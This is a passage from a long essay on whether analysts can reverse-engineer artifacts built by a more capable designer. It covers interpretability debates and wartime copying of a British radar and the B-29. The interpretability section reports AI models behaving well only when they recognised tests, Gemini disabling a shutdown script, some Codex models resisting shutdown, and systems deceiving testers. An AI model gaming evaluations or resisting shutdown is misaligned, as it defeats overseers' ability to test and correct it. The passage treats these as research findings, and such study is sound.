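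If useful ideas tend to occur to several people, an analyst who lacks one now may not lack it for long. This objection denies the dialogue's second premise, at least as a claim about what analysts can think of over several years. TsviBT accepts much of the objection, because the J-tree hint depends on people rediscovering the alien data structure. Luhn's career also fits Red's advice well. According to Stevens, Luhn knew more about textiles than about computer science, and he was working on practical problems in searching and organizing information.

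An analyst who is far behind the designer may be unable to do the work that would lead to the missing idea. People invented hash tables within about a decade of the first electronic computers, when they already had the machines and the problem, both of which a clockmaker in 1850 lacked. Rediscovery can also take too long to be useful. The designers of the DES cipher knew about a method of attack that outside researchers published only many years later. Known examples of rediscovery are also biased toward success, since nobody can list the ideas that people have failed to rediscover.

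### Crude theories can lead to better ones

Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes about physics and interpretability, replies to the dialogue in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*. He admires it but agrees with only about half of it. He argues that people have already reverse engineered something extremely alien, namely physics. Space, time, waves and particles all turned out to be very different from what anyone expected. Deep thinking contributed, but he gives more credit to people who adjusted old theories, collected data and tried to make sense of whatever didn't fit.

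His main example is quantum mechanics. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. For the next twenty-five years, physicists used measurements and rather arbitrary rules to build a theory of which orbits electrons could occupy. They admitted that it made no sense on close inspection, but it worked reasonably well. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg reworked tables of numbers from this theory into a far more coherent one.

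An even cruder idea had helped earlier. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, noticed that the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light fit the formula 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometers, where n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For n = 3, this gives the red line at about 656 nanometers. Balmer couldn't explain why the formula worked. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived it from a model of electron orbits that was wrong in important ways and became part of the theory Heisenberg replaced.

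This history counts against the third premise, that data does little to suggest the right explanation. Data suggested a formula, the formula suggested a flawed model, and the flawed model led to a better one. Vaintrob adds that physicists often reach the same theory by different routes, so they don't need one particular insight to get there.

Still, physicists had help that Green lacks. Max Born recognized that Heisenberg's tables followed the rules of matrices, which mathematicians had already studied for decades. Readers who discussed Vaintrob's essay suggested other reasons physics might be unusually easy. Physicists can collect almost unlimited data and test theories easily. What they learn about the parts of a system also often applies to the whole, which is much less true in biology or economics. One reply was that neural networks are even better than physics for data and testing, though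 messier and less suited to elegant mathematics.

Analysts are more likely to reach an idea they lack if half-right versions of it improve their predictions. Balmer's formula improved predictions of the hydrogen lines, so physicists had a reason to keep it. Some half-right ideas would help Green too, such as the idea that certain numbers are the addresses of other records. But a nearly correct guess at the hash function is useless. If Green adds up only the first two letters of each name, all four names land in the wrong bucket, and Green has no sign of being close. Interpretability researchers don't yet know how much of a large network is like the hydrogen lines and how much is like the hash function.

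### Testing without the idea

People can also find out what an artifact does without knowing the idea behind it. Green could enter Bob's name a thousand times and see whether the right extension comes back. Agler notes that Polanyi himself thought a person could use a machine skillfully without knowing how it works. Yudkowsky's medieval observers couldn't explain the cold air, but they would feel it as soon as someone switched the machine on.

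This limits what follows from the dialogue's three premises without disputing them. An analyst who can't explain an artifact may still be able to identify its function, and perhaps counter it or verify one of its properties. Nor does this refute Yudkowsky's argument about reading plans, but on this view people don't have to rely on reading, since they could try a plan on a small scale first.

Yudkowsky answers that a capable system can choose its visible behavior to deceive the people testing it. It could behave well in a small trial and differently when the stakes are higher. Some plans also can't be tried on a small scale, or can't be undone if they go wrong. Even without deception, a test can miss something, as happens with buyers of single-hose air conditioners.

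## The case that partial understanding is enough for most purposes

If people can test an artifact without having the designer's idea, they may often not need an explanation either. For example, a person can switch off a calculator without knowing the physics of its chip. On this third view, analysts should first decide what they need to do with the artifact, then aim for the level of success that purpose requires.

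Doctors have long used drugs without fully understanding them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. Before then, doctors knew roughly what aspirin did and how much to give, and that was enough to treat a headache. But they didn't know it was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Researchers found that link in the early 1980s, about ten years after Vane's discovery, which hadn't helped doctors foresee the danger either.

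Interpretability researchers are having a similar argument about neural networks, and some who used to want a complete explanation now aim for less.

### The hope of a complete scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a larger goal of building something like a very accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal an AI model's inner workings. He wanted it mainly to detect deception. Asking a system whether it is deceptive, he wrote, is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. A scan might also let developers block every "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. At present, people can discover jailbreaks only by trying them.

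Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He acknowledged that much work remained. His company had found more than 30 million features, the concepts a network represents, in one medium-sized model. It believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case it had found at most about 3 percent. *Interpretability Dreams*, a 2023 note by Amodei's colleague Chris Olah, described the main obstacle as superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so its neurons mix several concepts.

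### Why Neel Nanda changed his mind

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that looking inside AI systems was the only realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards for them. In May 2025 he explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he no longer believed this.

He agrees that a sufficiently capable system could say whatever people want to hear. But he thinks the argument for a scan applies a double standard, because it focuses on the flaws of outside testing and assumes that looking inside has no equally serious ones. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their results against. It is also very hard to show that something is absent, since an analyst who finds no sign of deception in a network may have missed it.

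Nanda suggests that a highly reliable method might need a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will achieve this for AI systems far more capable than people. He recommends combining many imperfect methods. Interpretability is useful here because its mistakes may differ from those of outside tests. Two checks that each miss a dangerous system 20 percent of the time will both miss it only 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but the second check adds nothing if they have the same blind spots. Meeting the 99.9 percent standard would take five independent checks with this miss rate, since four would still miss 0.16 percent of cases. Independence is also hard to count on if the system being tested looks for blind spots that the checks share.

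In the discussion of the essay, one reader suggested a way around the problem of proving absence. If people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that he might agree if the standard of understanding were strict enough. But he worried that the understood part would contain a very long list of small rules, each sensible by itself, whose combined effect nobody would know. He was more doubtful that anyone could reach 99.9 percent at all.

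He holds this view with some caution. He says he can't predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability, which he thinks could well happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### What his team does instead

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up on completely reverse engineering networks. They were disappointed with what they and others had achieved. They had also come to think that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the most important behavior, and a long tail of messy rules that researchers had made little progress on. Meanwhile, AI models had become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behavior directly.

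Their main example comes from a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behavior, the rate unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. To correct for this, the researchers compared the numbers inside the network when it read prompts like "you're in a test" with those when it read prompts about talking to a real user. Suppose a tiny network has three internal numbers, which are 2, 7 and 1 for the test prompts and 2, 3 and 1 for the real-user prompts. The differences are 0, 4 and 0, so the researchers would lower the second number by 4 whenever they ran a safety test. When Lindsey's team did the equivalent in Sonnet, it behaved harmfully in about 8 percent of cases.

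Nobody needed a full understanding of Sonnet to do this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the same month, Nanda said that the field's work toward near-complete understanding had been useless for the problem.

His team now measures its progress with what it calls proxy tasks. Researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future systems, then find a related task on which they can clearly succeed or fail today. For example, they may want to know whether a system that seems to disobey is malicious or merely confused. To practice, the team studied cases in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. They started with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. This suggested that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow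 the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

That explanation was narrow but real, because it predicted what would happen under a new instruction. It didn't carry over to every model, though. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about why, because they couldn't examine those models' internals.

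The team adopted proxy tasks after a frustrating experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's internal numbers as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. In early 2024 the team worked on making these rewritten versions more accurate. A smaller error was better, but nobody knew how small it had to be for the method to be useful. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the features. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

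A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but would miss a model that lies without writing them.

Anthropic's own interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully, but now gives more attention to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning, which Nanda had recommended as one of the easiest places to start, may miss more of what matters. The update therefore supports the pragmatists'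 choice of goals, but it also gives them reason to rely less on one of their favorite methods and makes methods that examine a model's internals more urgent.

### The case for continuing to seek a full explanation

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly because he thinks understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on. The Sonnet result shows why this might matter. Nanda and colleagues say the numbers Lindsey's team subtracted might also have carried something related to bad behavior. In that case, the subtraction itself might have caused the 8 percent, and the model might never misbehave in real use. Nanda and colleagues don't believe this happened, but they say researchers must check for it. Someone who could trace how those numbers affected the model's answers would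 have a much better way to check.

A partial account may also leave out the part that matters, just as the clockmaker's random sums would miss a planted error. If a hidden rule makes a model sabotage one request in a million, an explanation that omits the rule could still predict 99.9999 percent of the model's behavior, and researchers would have little reason to keep looking.

This is a good argument against relying on partial accounts, but it also makes the ambitious program harder. An explanation that covers nearly everything has the same weakness, so the program offers full protection only if researchers finish it and know they have.

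Mathematical proof can cover every case for very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* describes proofs of minimum accuracy for 151 small networks that pick the largest number from a list. One can prove such a result by running the network on every possible list, but knowing how the network works can make the proof much shorter, because one step can deal with many lists at once. However, a proof that a network is right at least 95 percent of the time would not rule out a planted error, and nobody can yet define "never deceives anyone" as precisely as "picks the largest number".

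Other critics worry about how the pragmatic approach changes what researchers study. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods that look inside a network require more resources than outside tests, yet have to compete with them on the same measurements. On this view, researchers then continue only the work that scores well, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. Nanda and colleagues can answer that a proxy task may itself test understanding. For example, in one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers had to find out what it was.

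A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. The group concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether a line of work is leading anywhere. Newton's work would have failed this check, but so would most ideas that people spend years on and that turn out to be wrong.

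The ambitious side has also become more hopeful that the goal is reachable. Nick Cammarata worked with Olah on some of the early evidence for superposition, and in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. He also argued that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study networks directly without untangling them first. They would still have to work out what millions of understandable parts do together, which was Nanda's worry about the long list of sensible rules.

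In practice the two programs overlap a good deal. Amodei wrote that progress in interpretability is not all-or-nothing, and Nanda's team says it would welcome a complex method from the ambitious program if it worked. Nanda doesn't claim that partial understanding would make a superintelligent system safe. He thinks that people must either not build one, rely on less capable AI systems to find better methods, or go ahead without fully reliable safeguards. He considers complete understanding unnecessary for diagnosing a confused model. He thinks it is unattainable when the goal is to guarantee that a superintelligence isn't deceptive, but that doesn't mean partial understanding would be enough for such a guarantee.

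### Where the three views part

Optimists, pessimists and pragmatists disagree mainly about five things, and historical cases can provide evidence on each of them.

1. Whether the analyst shares the designer's science. Pessimists expect a far more capable designer to use ideas that people lack and won't find in time. Optimists think that people can often pick up the idea or check the result without it. For pragmatists this matters only when the job requires an explanation.
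2. Whether the object shows how it was made. Someone who wants to copy a machine may need process knowledge. Someone investigating why an AI system misbehaved may need to know which training examples were responsible, and the weights don't list them.
3. Whether the designer conceals. Pragmatists rely heavily on tests, which a system may recognize and choose to pass. Ambitious researchers hope that a system will find its inner workings harder to fake than its answers.
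4. Whether a check can replace an explanation. Optimists think that it often can, or that people can insist on work that they can check. Pessimists doubt this for plans with many consequences.
5. Whether instruments and AI assistants help enough. Anthropic already uses AI to label the features it finds. But if the assistants do work that people can't check, people need some other reason to trust them.

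## When analysts share the designer's science: a captured radar and a copied bomber

During and after the Second World War, German engineers rebuilt a British radar set from wreckage and Soviet engineers copied an American bomber, machines that their own countries could not yet make. Both groups had a working copy within two years. The usual explanation is that they already knew the physics and only had to solve problems of manufacture. This is largely right, although the Germans had known the relevant physics for years without using it.

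### The radar from Rotterdam

On 3 February 1943 a British Stirling bomber crashed near Rotterdam. It carried H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground below so that crews could find towns at night or through cloud. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the British had first used H2S on operations four days earlier.

The British had hesitated for a long time to use the set over Germany because it contained a secret device called a cavity magnetron, a powerful source of short radio waves. For a while they worked on a version with a weaker device, the klystron, partly because a captured klystron would mislead the Germans about how far British research had got, according to *Cavity magnetron* (Ciardiello, 2019). Bernard Lovell, who worked on H2S, recalled in a Web of Stories interview that an American delegation came over in 1942 to tell the British they would lose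 the war if they used the magnetron over Germany.

A cavity magnetron is a copper block with a round central hole surrounded by several smaller hollows, called cavities. Each cavity opens into the central hole through a narrow slot. A heated rod in the center gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls them outward, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle the rod. As they sweep past the slots, they make currents in the cavities oscillate, much as blowing across the top of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The size of the cavities largely determines the wavelength, which was about 9 centimeters in the H2S radar.

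Short waves can form a narrow beam without a huge antenna. The beam's width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna one meter across sends 9-centimeter waves into a beam about 6 degrees wide. With the 55-centimeter waves of Germany's Würzburg radar, the same antenna would produce a beam almost 40 degrees wide, far too broad to pick out a town from the fields around it. Other devices could produce short waves, but only weakly. Galati, Blanchard and van Genderen (2014), in *The cavity magnetron*, put the magnetron's gain in power at about a hundredfold.

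### What Germany already knew

The magnetron was less of a secret than the British thought. Hans Erich Hollmann had filed a German patent on a four-cavity version in 1935. Soviet researchers built cavity magnetrons in Leningrad in 1936 and 1937 and published the work in 1940. In May 1945 Allied officers questioned a Professor Scherzer, who had helped direct German radio research. *Interrogation of Prof. Scherzer of the BHF* (Friend, Maddison and colleagues, 1945) reports that accounts of the Soviet device reached Germany early in the war but attracted little interest. A German engineer who examined the Rotterdam wreck recognized the design. Lovell told Web of Stories that the engineer's February 1943 report called the magnetron a copy of a Russian patent, and that he nearly fell out of his chair when he read it about sixty years later.

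German industry had just given up on such short waves, as Bauer (2004) recounts in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*. Hitler had ordered an end to every project that was not sure to reach the front within six months. Wilhelm Runge, who ran radar development at the electronics firm Telefunken, also saw no use for centimeter waves in radar. He thought objects would reflect a narrow beam as a mirror does, so too little of it would return to the radar. The centimeter-wave laboratories closed in November 1942. The air ministry declared the decision irrevocable on 15 January 1943, nineteen days before the Stirling crashed.

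Runge was wrong about how targets reflect a radar beam. Towns and aircraft have many corners and rough surfaces that scatter some of it back. German engineers could have discovered this by experiment, but before they had drawn any circuit diagrams of the captured set, they could infer that the approach worked, since the British would hardly have put a useless radar into their bombers.

### From wreckage to test flights

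On 22 February a committee of scientists, officers and industrial engineers met in Berlin with wide powers to respond. Its 525 pages of minutes survived the war. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) goes through them meeting by meeting, so this case has an unusually good record of what the analysts knew at each date. The participants edited some of the minutes afterward, but they were writing for colleagues who needed to know what did not yet work.

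The committee decided to copy six complete sets and later raised the number to twenty. Bauer thinks copying was sensible because a new design would have taken at least a year, and engineers could swap German and captured British parts in a faithful copy.

By 17 March the analysts had the remains of a second H2S, and interrogations of captured airmen had confirmed their expectation that the set was mainly for navigation. They had therefore reached the first level of success, identifying the function, within six weeks of the crash. By then Telefunken also had its own magnetron to compare with the British one, and Bauer infers that Telefunken's was already a working copy.

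By 8 April most of the circuit diagrams were ready, along with mechanical drawings and wooden models. But the display was too badly damaged in both specimens for the engineers to reconstruct, so they designed a simplified one. They had also concluded that the Allies would probably move to still shorter waves to get a sharper picture. They had not seen any such equipment, but they were right. The Americans were developing a 3-centimeter set, which the Germans later captured too.

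On 19 May Karl Steimel, who ran Telefunken's vacuum tube laboratory, reported that it had delivered four copied magnetrons. On 1 June the committee saw the first set from the production batch. The set still needed a few days of wiring, and all its vacuum tubes were German.

Testing went less well. In June Telefunken installed a set made mostly of original British modules on a bunker in Berlin. The picture got worse in air trials at 6,000 meters. An air force engineer proposed taking along a cooperative prisoner to judge whether the German installation was as good as the original. In July the committee heard that a test flight had shown recognizable landmarks but not always a clear map, and that the range was 6 kilometers when it should have been at least 20. Electrical sparking was also a problem at altitude, because thin air insulates less well.

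Bauer isn't sure what the 6 kilometers meant. The set may have been insensitive, or ground reflections may have obscured the picture. In either case, the analysts had copied the parts well enough to get a picture within six months, but they did not yet have a radar as good as the one that had crashed. Bauer's account also doesn't make clear how many of the parts in the analysts' set were British.

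### A warning receiver needs less understanding

The same committee also ordered receivers that could detect H2S, which was an easier job. A radar's signal weakens on its way to the target, and the echo weakens again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, while the signal reaching the target falls only with the square. At ten times the distance, the echo is 10,000 times weaker and the signal at the target is 100 times weaker. Even a rather crude receiver, on the ground or in a fighter, can therefore pick up a bomber's radar from far away.

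The main German receiver, Naxos, was crude in this sense. It had no tuning. A simple detector fed the signal from the antenna into an amplifier, which multiplied it about a million times. The antenna spun at roughly 1,300 turns a minute, so it could catch several pulses each time the H2S beam swept past. A screen showed the direction of the pulses but not the distance to their source. To design Naxos, engineers needed to know the pulse rate and approximate wavelength of H2S, but not how to make a magnetron. Much of the amplifier came from obsolete radio modules that the air force had in storage.

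By 19 May the German navy was using five Naxos sets, probably for trials. The night-fighter version made its first test flight on 11 September, and in October a Naxos on a tower detected bombers 180 to 200 kilometers away. British intelligence found that the Germans were plotting H2S transmissions by late November 1943, less than ten months after the crash. In December the committee's chairman, Leo Brandt, predicted that the Allies would have to limit radar use to short periods near the target. The following July, British signals staff recommended that bombers keep H2S off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory. By January 1945 the Germans had 450 sets of one night-fighter version in service.

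Other countermeasures did worse. A jammer looked good in trials in June 1943, but by December the committee had concluded that it was far too weak. Floating reflectors were supposed to hide lakes, which bomber crews used as landmarks, but an operator could make a lake reappear by turning down the radar's sensitivity. The Germans learned to find the bombers by their radar but not to stop the radar from working.

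### What the copies did not explain

The German sets gradually improved, though not always for reasons anyone understood. In October 1943 the committee heard that copy number 4 had a range of 60 to 70 kilometers, far longer than the others'. Bauer guesses that it happened to have a good detector, magnetron and pulse generator.

In spring 1944 the engineers restored an almost undamaged British set from a crash near Wiesbaden. It gave much better pictures than their earlier specimens and copies, and they didn't know why. One committee member suggested swapping its modules one at a time to see which made the difference. Swapping parts is more informative than the clockmaker's method of removing them, because the machine keeps running. By the end of May, engineers had improved one of the copies until they judged it as good as the Wiesbaden set.

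Steimel also wanted to know why British transmitters were more powerful than German ones. In February 1944 he concluded that the British must be applying a higher voltage to the magnetron. By May he had reported that raising the voltage by 20 percent increased the German copy's output from a nominal 10 kilowatts to as much as 50. His explanation led to a change that worked, which is a good sign that he understood the mechanism.

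A later German magnetron shows that by 1944 the Germans understood the device well enough to design a new one. Ciardiello describes the LMS12, a 3-centimeter magnetron that Telefunken designed after the Germans captured American equipment. It had 18 cavities instead of the usual 12, probably so that it could work with a weaker magnet, and its construction was unlike any Allied tube. It was also inefficient, turning only about 6 percent of the input power into radio waves. American researchers had tried 18 cavities in 1941 and had trouble because the cavities could oscillate in several competing patterns, and the Germans may have run into the same problem.

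British analysts also shared the science behind German radar but could not fully explain a captured set. In February 1942 British troops raided Bruneval on the French coast and brought back the main parts of a Würzburg radar and a German operator. They had not been able to bring the display unit. According to Bauer, the British report on the radar shows that they did not understand quite a bit of how it worked.

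Access to the object mattered just as much for SN-2, a radar that German night fighters began using in the second half of 1943. Its antenna rods were the right length for about 130 megahertz, but small coils inside the fittings lowered the working frequency to around 90. *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (Centre for German Communication and related Technology, 2006) quotes the British intelligence historian Harry Hinsley on the British effort to understand the radar. Bomber losses made it obvious that the Germans had something new, but for months British analysts had only scattered hints about it, then an agent's sketch and some combat film. On 13 July 1944 a German crew landed a fully equipped night fighter in England, apparently by mistake, and the British had a countermeasure in use within ten days. They had understood the physics of antennas just as well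 in January, but had no specimen to examine.

### Capacity or competence

Bauer argues that the Germans had the competence to understand the captured technology but lacked capacity because of bombing, shortages and too few qualified engineers. He disputes the impression, common in postwar accounts, that they did not understand it.

The production figures support him. In June 1943 the committee wanted at least ten magnetrons a week and got about six. By late July one supplier, the Sanitas Works, was making ten a week alone, but around the beginning of September bombs destroyed the part of its factory that made them. Telefunken took over, and in December it could deliver only five a month when the committee wanted a hundred. Germany was also short of the cobalt needed for strong permanent magnets, so some copies used magnets from British wrecks. In October the engineers had only two instruments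 for measuring receiver sensitivity. A single experimental tube could hold up a production line for a day.

The redesigned German set, called Berlin, shows the same pattern. It was about half the size of H2S and 60 percent lighter. At least nine trial sets existed by February 1944, and about 35 had been delivered by mid-1944. Bauer estimates that German firms built about 500, of which perhaps 100 were in working use when the war ended. The engineers had a good design more than a year before the end of the war, but it came too late to affect the outcome.

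Bauer's explanation is incomplete. The poor range in July came before the bombing of the Sanitas Works, and at first nobody could say why the Wiesbaden set was better. Some of the difficulty was in practical skills, such as making reliable detectors and joining glass to metal, rather than in theory or factory space. Before the crash, the obstacle had been a misjudgment of what short waves were good for. German engineers could have read about a cavity magnetron in 1940, but for almost three years they built no radar with one. Once they had a British set, they got one into the air in less than five months. Shared physics made that speed possible, but the engineers also needed a working example and a committee that could give orders to a whole industry.

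### Copying a B-29

The Soviet Union got its B-29s by luck, after the United States had refused its requests for some. In 1944 several of the American bombers, on missions against Japan and Japanese-held territory, ended up in the Soviet Far East, where the authorities kept them. Three could fly, and a fourth, which had crashed, supplied parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the war, with pressurized cabins and guns that gunners aimed remotely through an analog computer.

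The B-29's function was obvious, and Stalin wanted a fleet of the bombers rather than a way to counter them. In June 1945 he ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft within two years, and cancelled Tupolev's own long-range bomber project. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* gives the fullest account. It rests largely on the memoirs of Leonid Kerber, who worked closely with Tupolev and admired him, so it may portray the management too favorably.

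Tupolev's team took one aircraft apart, kept a second as a reference and left the third to test pilots. They measured, photographed and numbered each part, worked out what it was made of, and gave it to a design team to reproduce. About 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes took part. Smithsonian magazine reports about 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gives the same figures, but it reports on the same research. Other accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings, so at least one writer has probably confused the two.

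Stalin demanded an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others. Engineers who copied a part exactly also didn't need to know why it had that shape. Tupolev's team even reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage. Kerber said they did such things to keep the secret police from accusing them of disobedience, so the patch doesn't prove that they copied blindly.

The Soviet engineers could not copy everything, and they had to understand the parts they changed. The B-29's standard skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimeters, but Soviet mills worked in metric sizes. Using 1.8-millimeter sheet everywhere would have made the skin about 13 percent heavier, while using thinner sheet everywhere would have weakened it. So the engineers calculated how much strength each part needed and chose thicknesses between 0.8 and 1.8 millimeters. The finished Tu-4 weighed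 only about one percent more than the B-29.

The Soviets also used their own engine, the ASh-73TK, whose designers had learned from years of building American Wright engines under license. According to FAS's *Tu-4 BULL*, the engine kept the B-29's turbocompressor, which feeds it extra air at altitude, and its heat-resistant bearings. The Soviets also reproduced the computer that aimed the guns, which surprised Western observers. But they could not make tires large enough for the landing gear, so they sent agents to buy some in the West. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* adds that the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tires and brakes in 1946.

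The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, just under 23 months after the order. The year before, Western experts had rejected a German newspaper's report of the project because they thought Soviet industry was not advanced enough. When three of the bombers appeared at an air show in August, some observers hoped they were the missing American ones. Then a passenger version flew past, with a Soviet-designed fuselage joined to the wings and tail of the B-29 the Soviets had taken apart. The passenger version had first flown in November 1946, so by then the Soviets understood the B-29 well enough to make a major change to it.

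The early Tu-4s had engine fires, runaway propellers and landing gear that jammed. American crews knew some of these faults, because the B-29 had gone into service before it was fully developed. CBS News quoted the director of the Tupolev Museum telling an audience, "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones." The bomber became properly operational in 1948 and 1949, and Soviet factories built about 850, but it could not fly to the United States and back.

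### How far behind the analysts were

Both groups had more than the object to work from. The Germans had prisoners who knew how crews used H2S. The Soviets found several manuals aboard the B-29s, and their intelligence service had already collected others, along with photographs and stolen technical material. FAS mentions a defector's claim that the Soviets had partial blueprints as early as 1943. No one can say how much time this extra information saved, but it makes both cases weaker evidence about what analysts can learn from a specimen alone.

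Copying was not dramatically faster than designing, either. British researchers got their first cavity magnetron working in February 1940, and by September a set on land had detected a surfaced submarine 11 kilometers away, according to University of Edinburgh (2024). That took seven months, while the Germans took less than five to get from the wreck to trials in the air. Boeing took about 25 months from the order for prototypes in August 1940 to the B-29's first flight, only two months more than Tupolev took to copy it. The comparison is a little unfair to the copyists, because the Germans worked under bombing and the first Tu-4 was already a production aircraft. Still, having a specimen seems to have reduced the copyists' uncertainty more than their development time, which fits Mansfield's finding that imitators saved only part of the innovator's time.

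The gaps were small. Ingenium reports that the Soviet air force expected a long-range bomber of its own design to enter service in the early 1950s, so copying the B-29 saved perhaps two to four years. Tupolev believed that his cancelled design could eventually have beaten the B-29 on range and payload. The Germans were about three years behind on high-power magnetrons, and in 1945 British Bomber Command judged that they had begun to catch up. In terms of the five levels, both groups identified the function almost at once and had a working copy within two years. They could check its performance against an original, and they came to understand the machine well enough to modify it. The Germans also partly countered H2S.

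These results are good evidence that engineers who know the theory can close a production gap of a few years if a government gives the work high priority. This may be less true of later, more complex weapons. The two cases provide very little evidence about closing a concept gap, because nothing essential in H2S or the B-29 depended on an idea that was new to the analysts. Engineers in 1880 would have found the Rotterdam wreck far more puzzling. They had Maxwell's equations, but nobody had yet produced radio waves on purpose or discovered the electron.

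## When the finished object does not show how it was made

The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 could measure its tires as accurately as they liked, but they still had to buy tires in the West. Nobody can work out from a tire's dimensions how to mix the rubber or how long to heat it. Without this process knowledge, an analyst may be unable to copy an object that he can measure exactly.

Suppose a potter wants to copy a porcelain bowl that is 14 centimeters across. He shapes wet clay to exactly that width and fires it. Clay shrinks as it dries and bakes, and if this clay shrinks by 15 percent, his copy will be only 11.9 centimeters across. He should have made the wet bowl about 16.5 centimeters wide. He can't get that figure by measuring the original, because it depends on the clay and the heat of the kiln. He can find it by trial and error, using the size of each failed copy to correct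 the next. If his copies crack, the problem is harder, because the cause could be the clay, the drying, the kiln or something he hasn't thought of.

Some process knowledge is in written recipes that the analyst hasn't seen. Some is tacit, a skill that workers have but couldn't fully write down. Makers may also do something without realizing it matters, so nobody has that knowledge.

### The screw in the gun barrel

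In 1543, according to Japanese accounts, a ship carrying Portuguese traders reached Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. The island's lord bought two matchlock guns and told a local smith to copy them. The main source is the *Teppōki*, a chronicle that a monk wrote for the lord's family in 1606. In its account, the smith copied the gun's shape but didn't know how to close the back end of the barrel. The next year another foreign ship brought a smith who taught him how, and within about a year the island had made several dozen guns.

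A screw plug closed the Portuguese barrel. It had to withstand the explosion of the powder and still come out for cleaning. A good smith could file the plug's thread by eye, but the matching thread was inside a narrow tube, where a file is of little use. European gunsmiths could cut it with a tap, a hardened screw with sharp edges, but a finished thread doesn't show what tool made it. Japanese smiths were excellent ironworkers with no tradition of making screws, so they probably had a small concept gap and also lacked the tool.

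Later Japanese gunsmiths seem to have used a different method, hammering the hot barrel around a finished screw. The gunsmiths of Kunitomo, near Kyoto, had their own story about the discovery, in which one of them understood the screw after hollowing out a radish with a chipped knife and seeing the spiral groove it left. If there is any truth in this, a smith could solve the problem without a teacher, and the instruction on Tanegashima mainly saved time. Both stories flatter the people who told them, so the details are doubtful. But the family behind the chronicle had little reason to invent a foreign teacher, since they would have gained more credit if a local smith had solved the problem alone.

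### Porcelain

European potters needed far longer to copy Chinese porcelain, which reached Europe in growing quantities after the Portuguese opened the sea route to Asia. It was white, hard and thin enough to let light through. Chinese potters made it from kaolin, a white clay that keeps its shape at very high temperatures, and a ground rock that melts into glass at around 1,300 degrees Celsius and fills the gaps between the clay particles. The two fuse in the kiln, so a European who broke a cup saw one uniform material. Some writers thought the Chinese made porcelain from ground shells that they buried for decades.

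Francesco de' Medici, the grand duke of Tuscany, paid for experiments in Florence, and from about 1575 his workshop made the earliest surviving European imitations of Chinese porcelain. Porcelain looks like cloudy glass, so the potters mixed white clay with the ingredients of glass. Their pieces were white and somewhat translucent, but they were softer than the Chinese ones and tended to warp. In Rekoff's terms they were surrogates, because they could replace a Chinese dish at the table but were made of a different material. Production ended soon after Francesco died in 1587, and only sixty or seventy pieces are known today.

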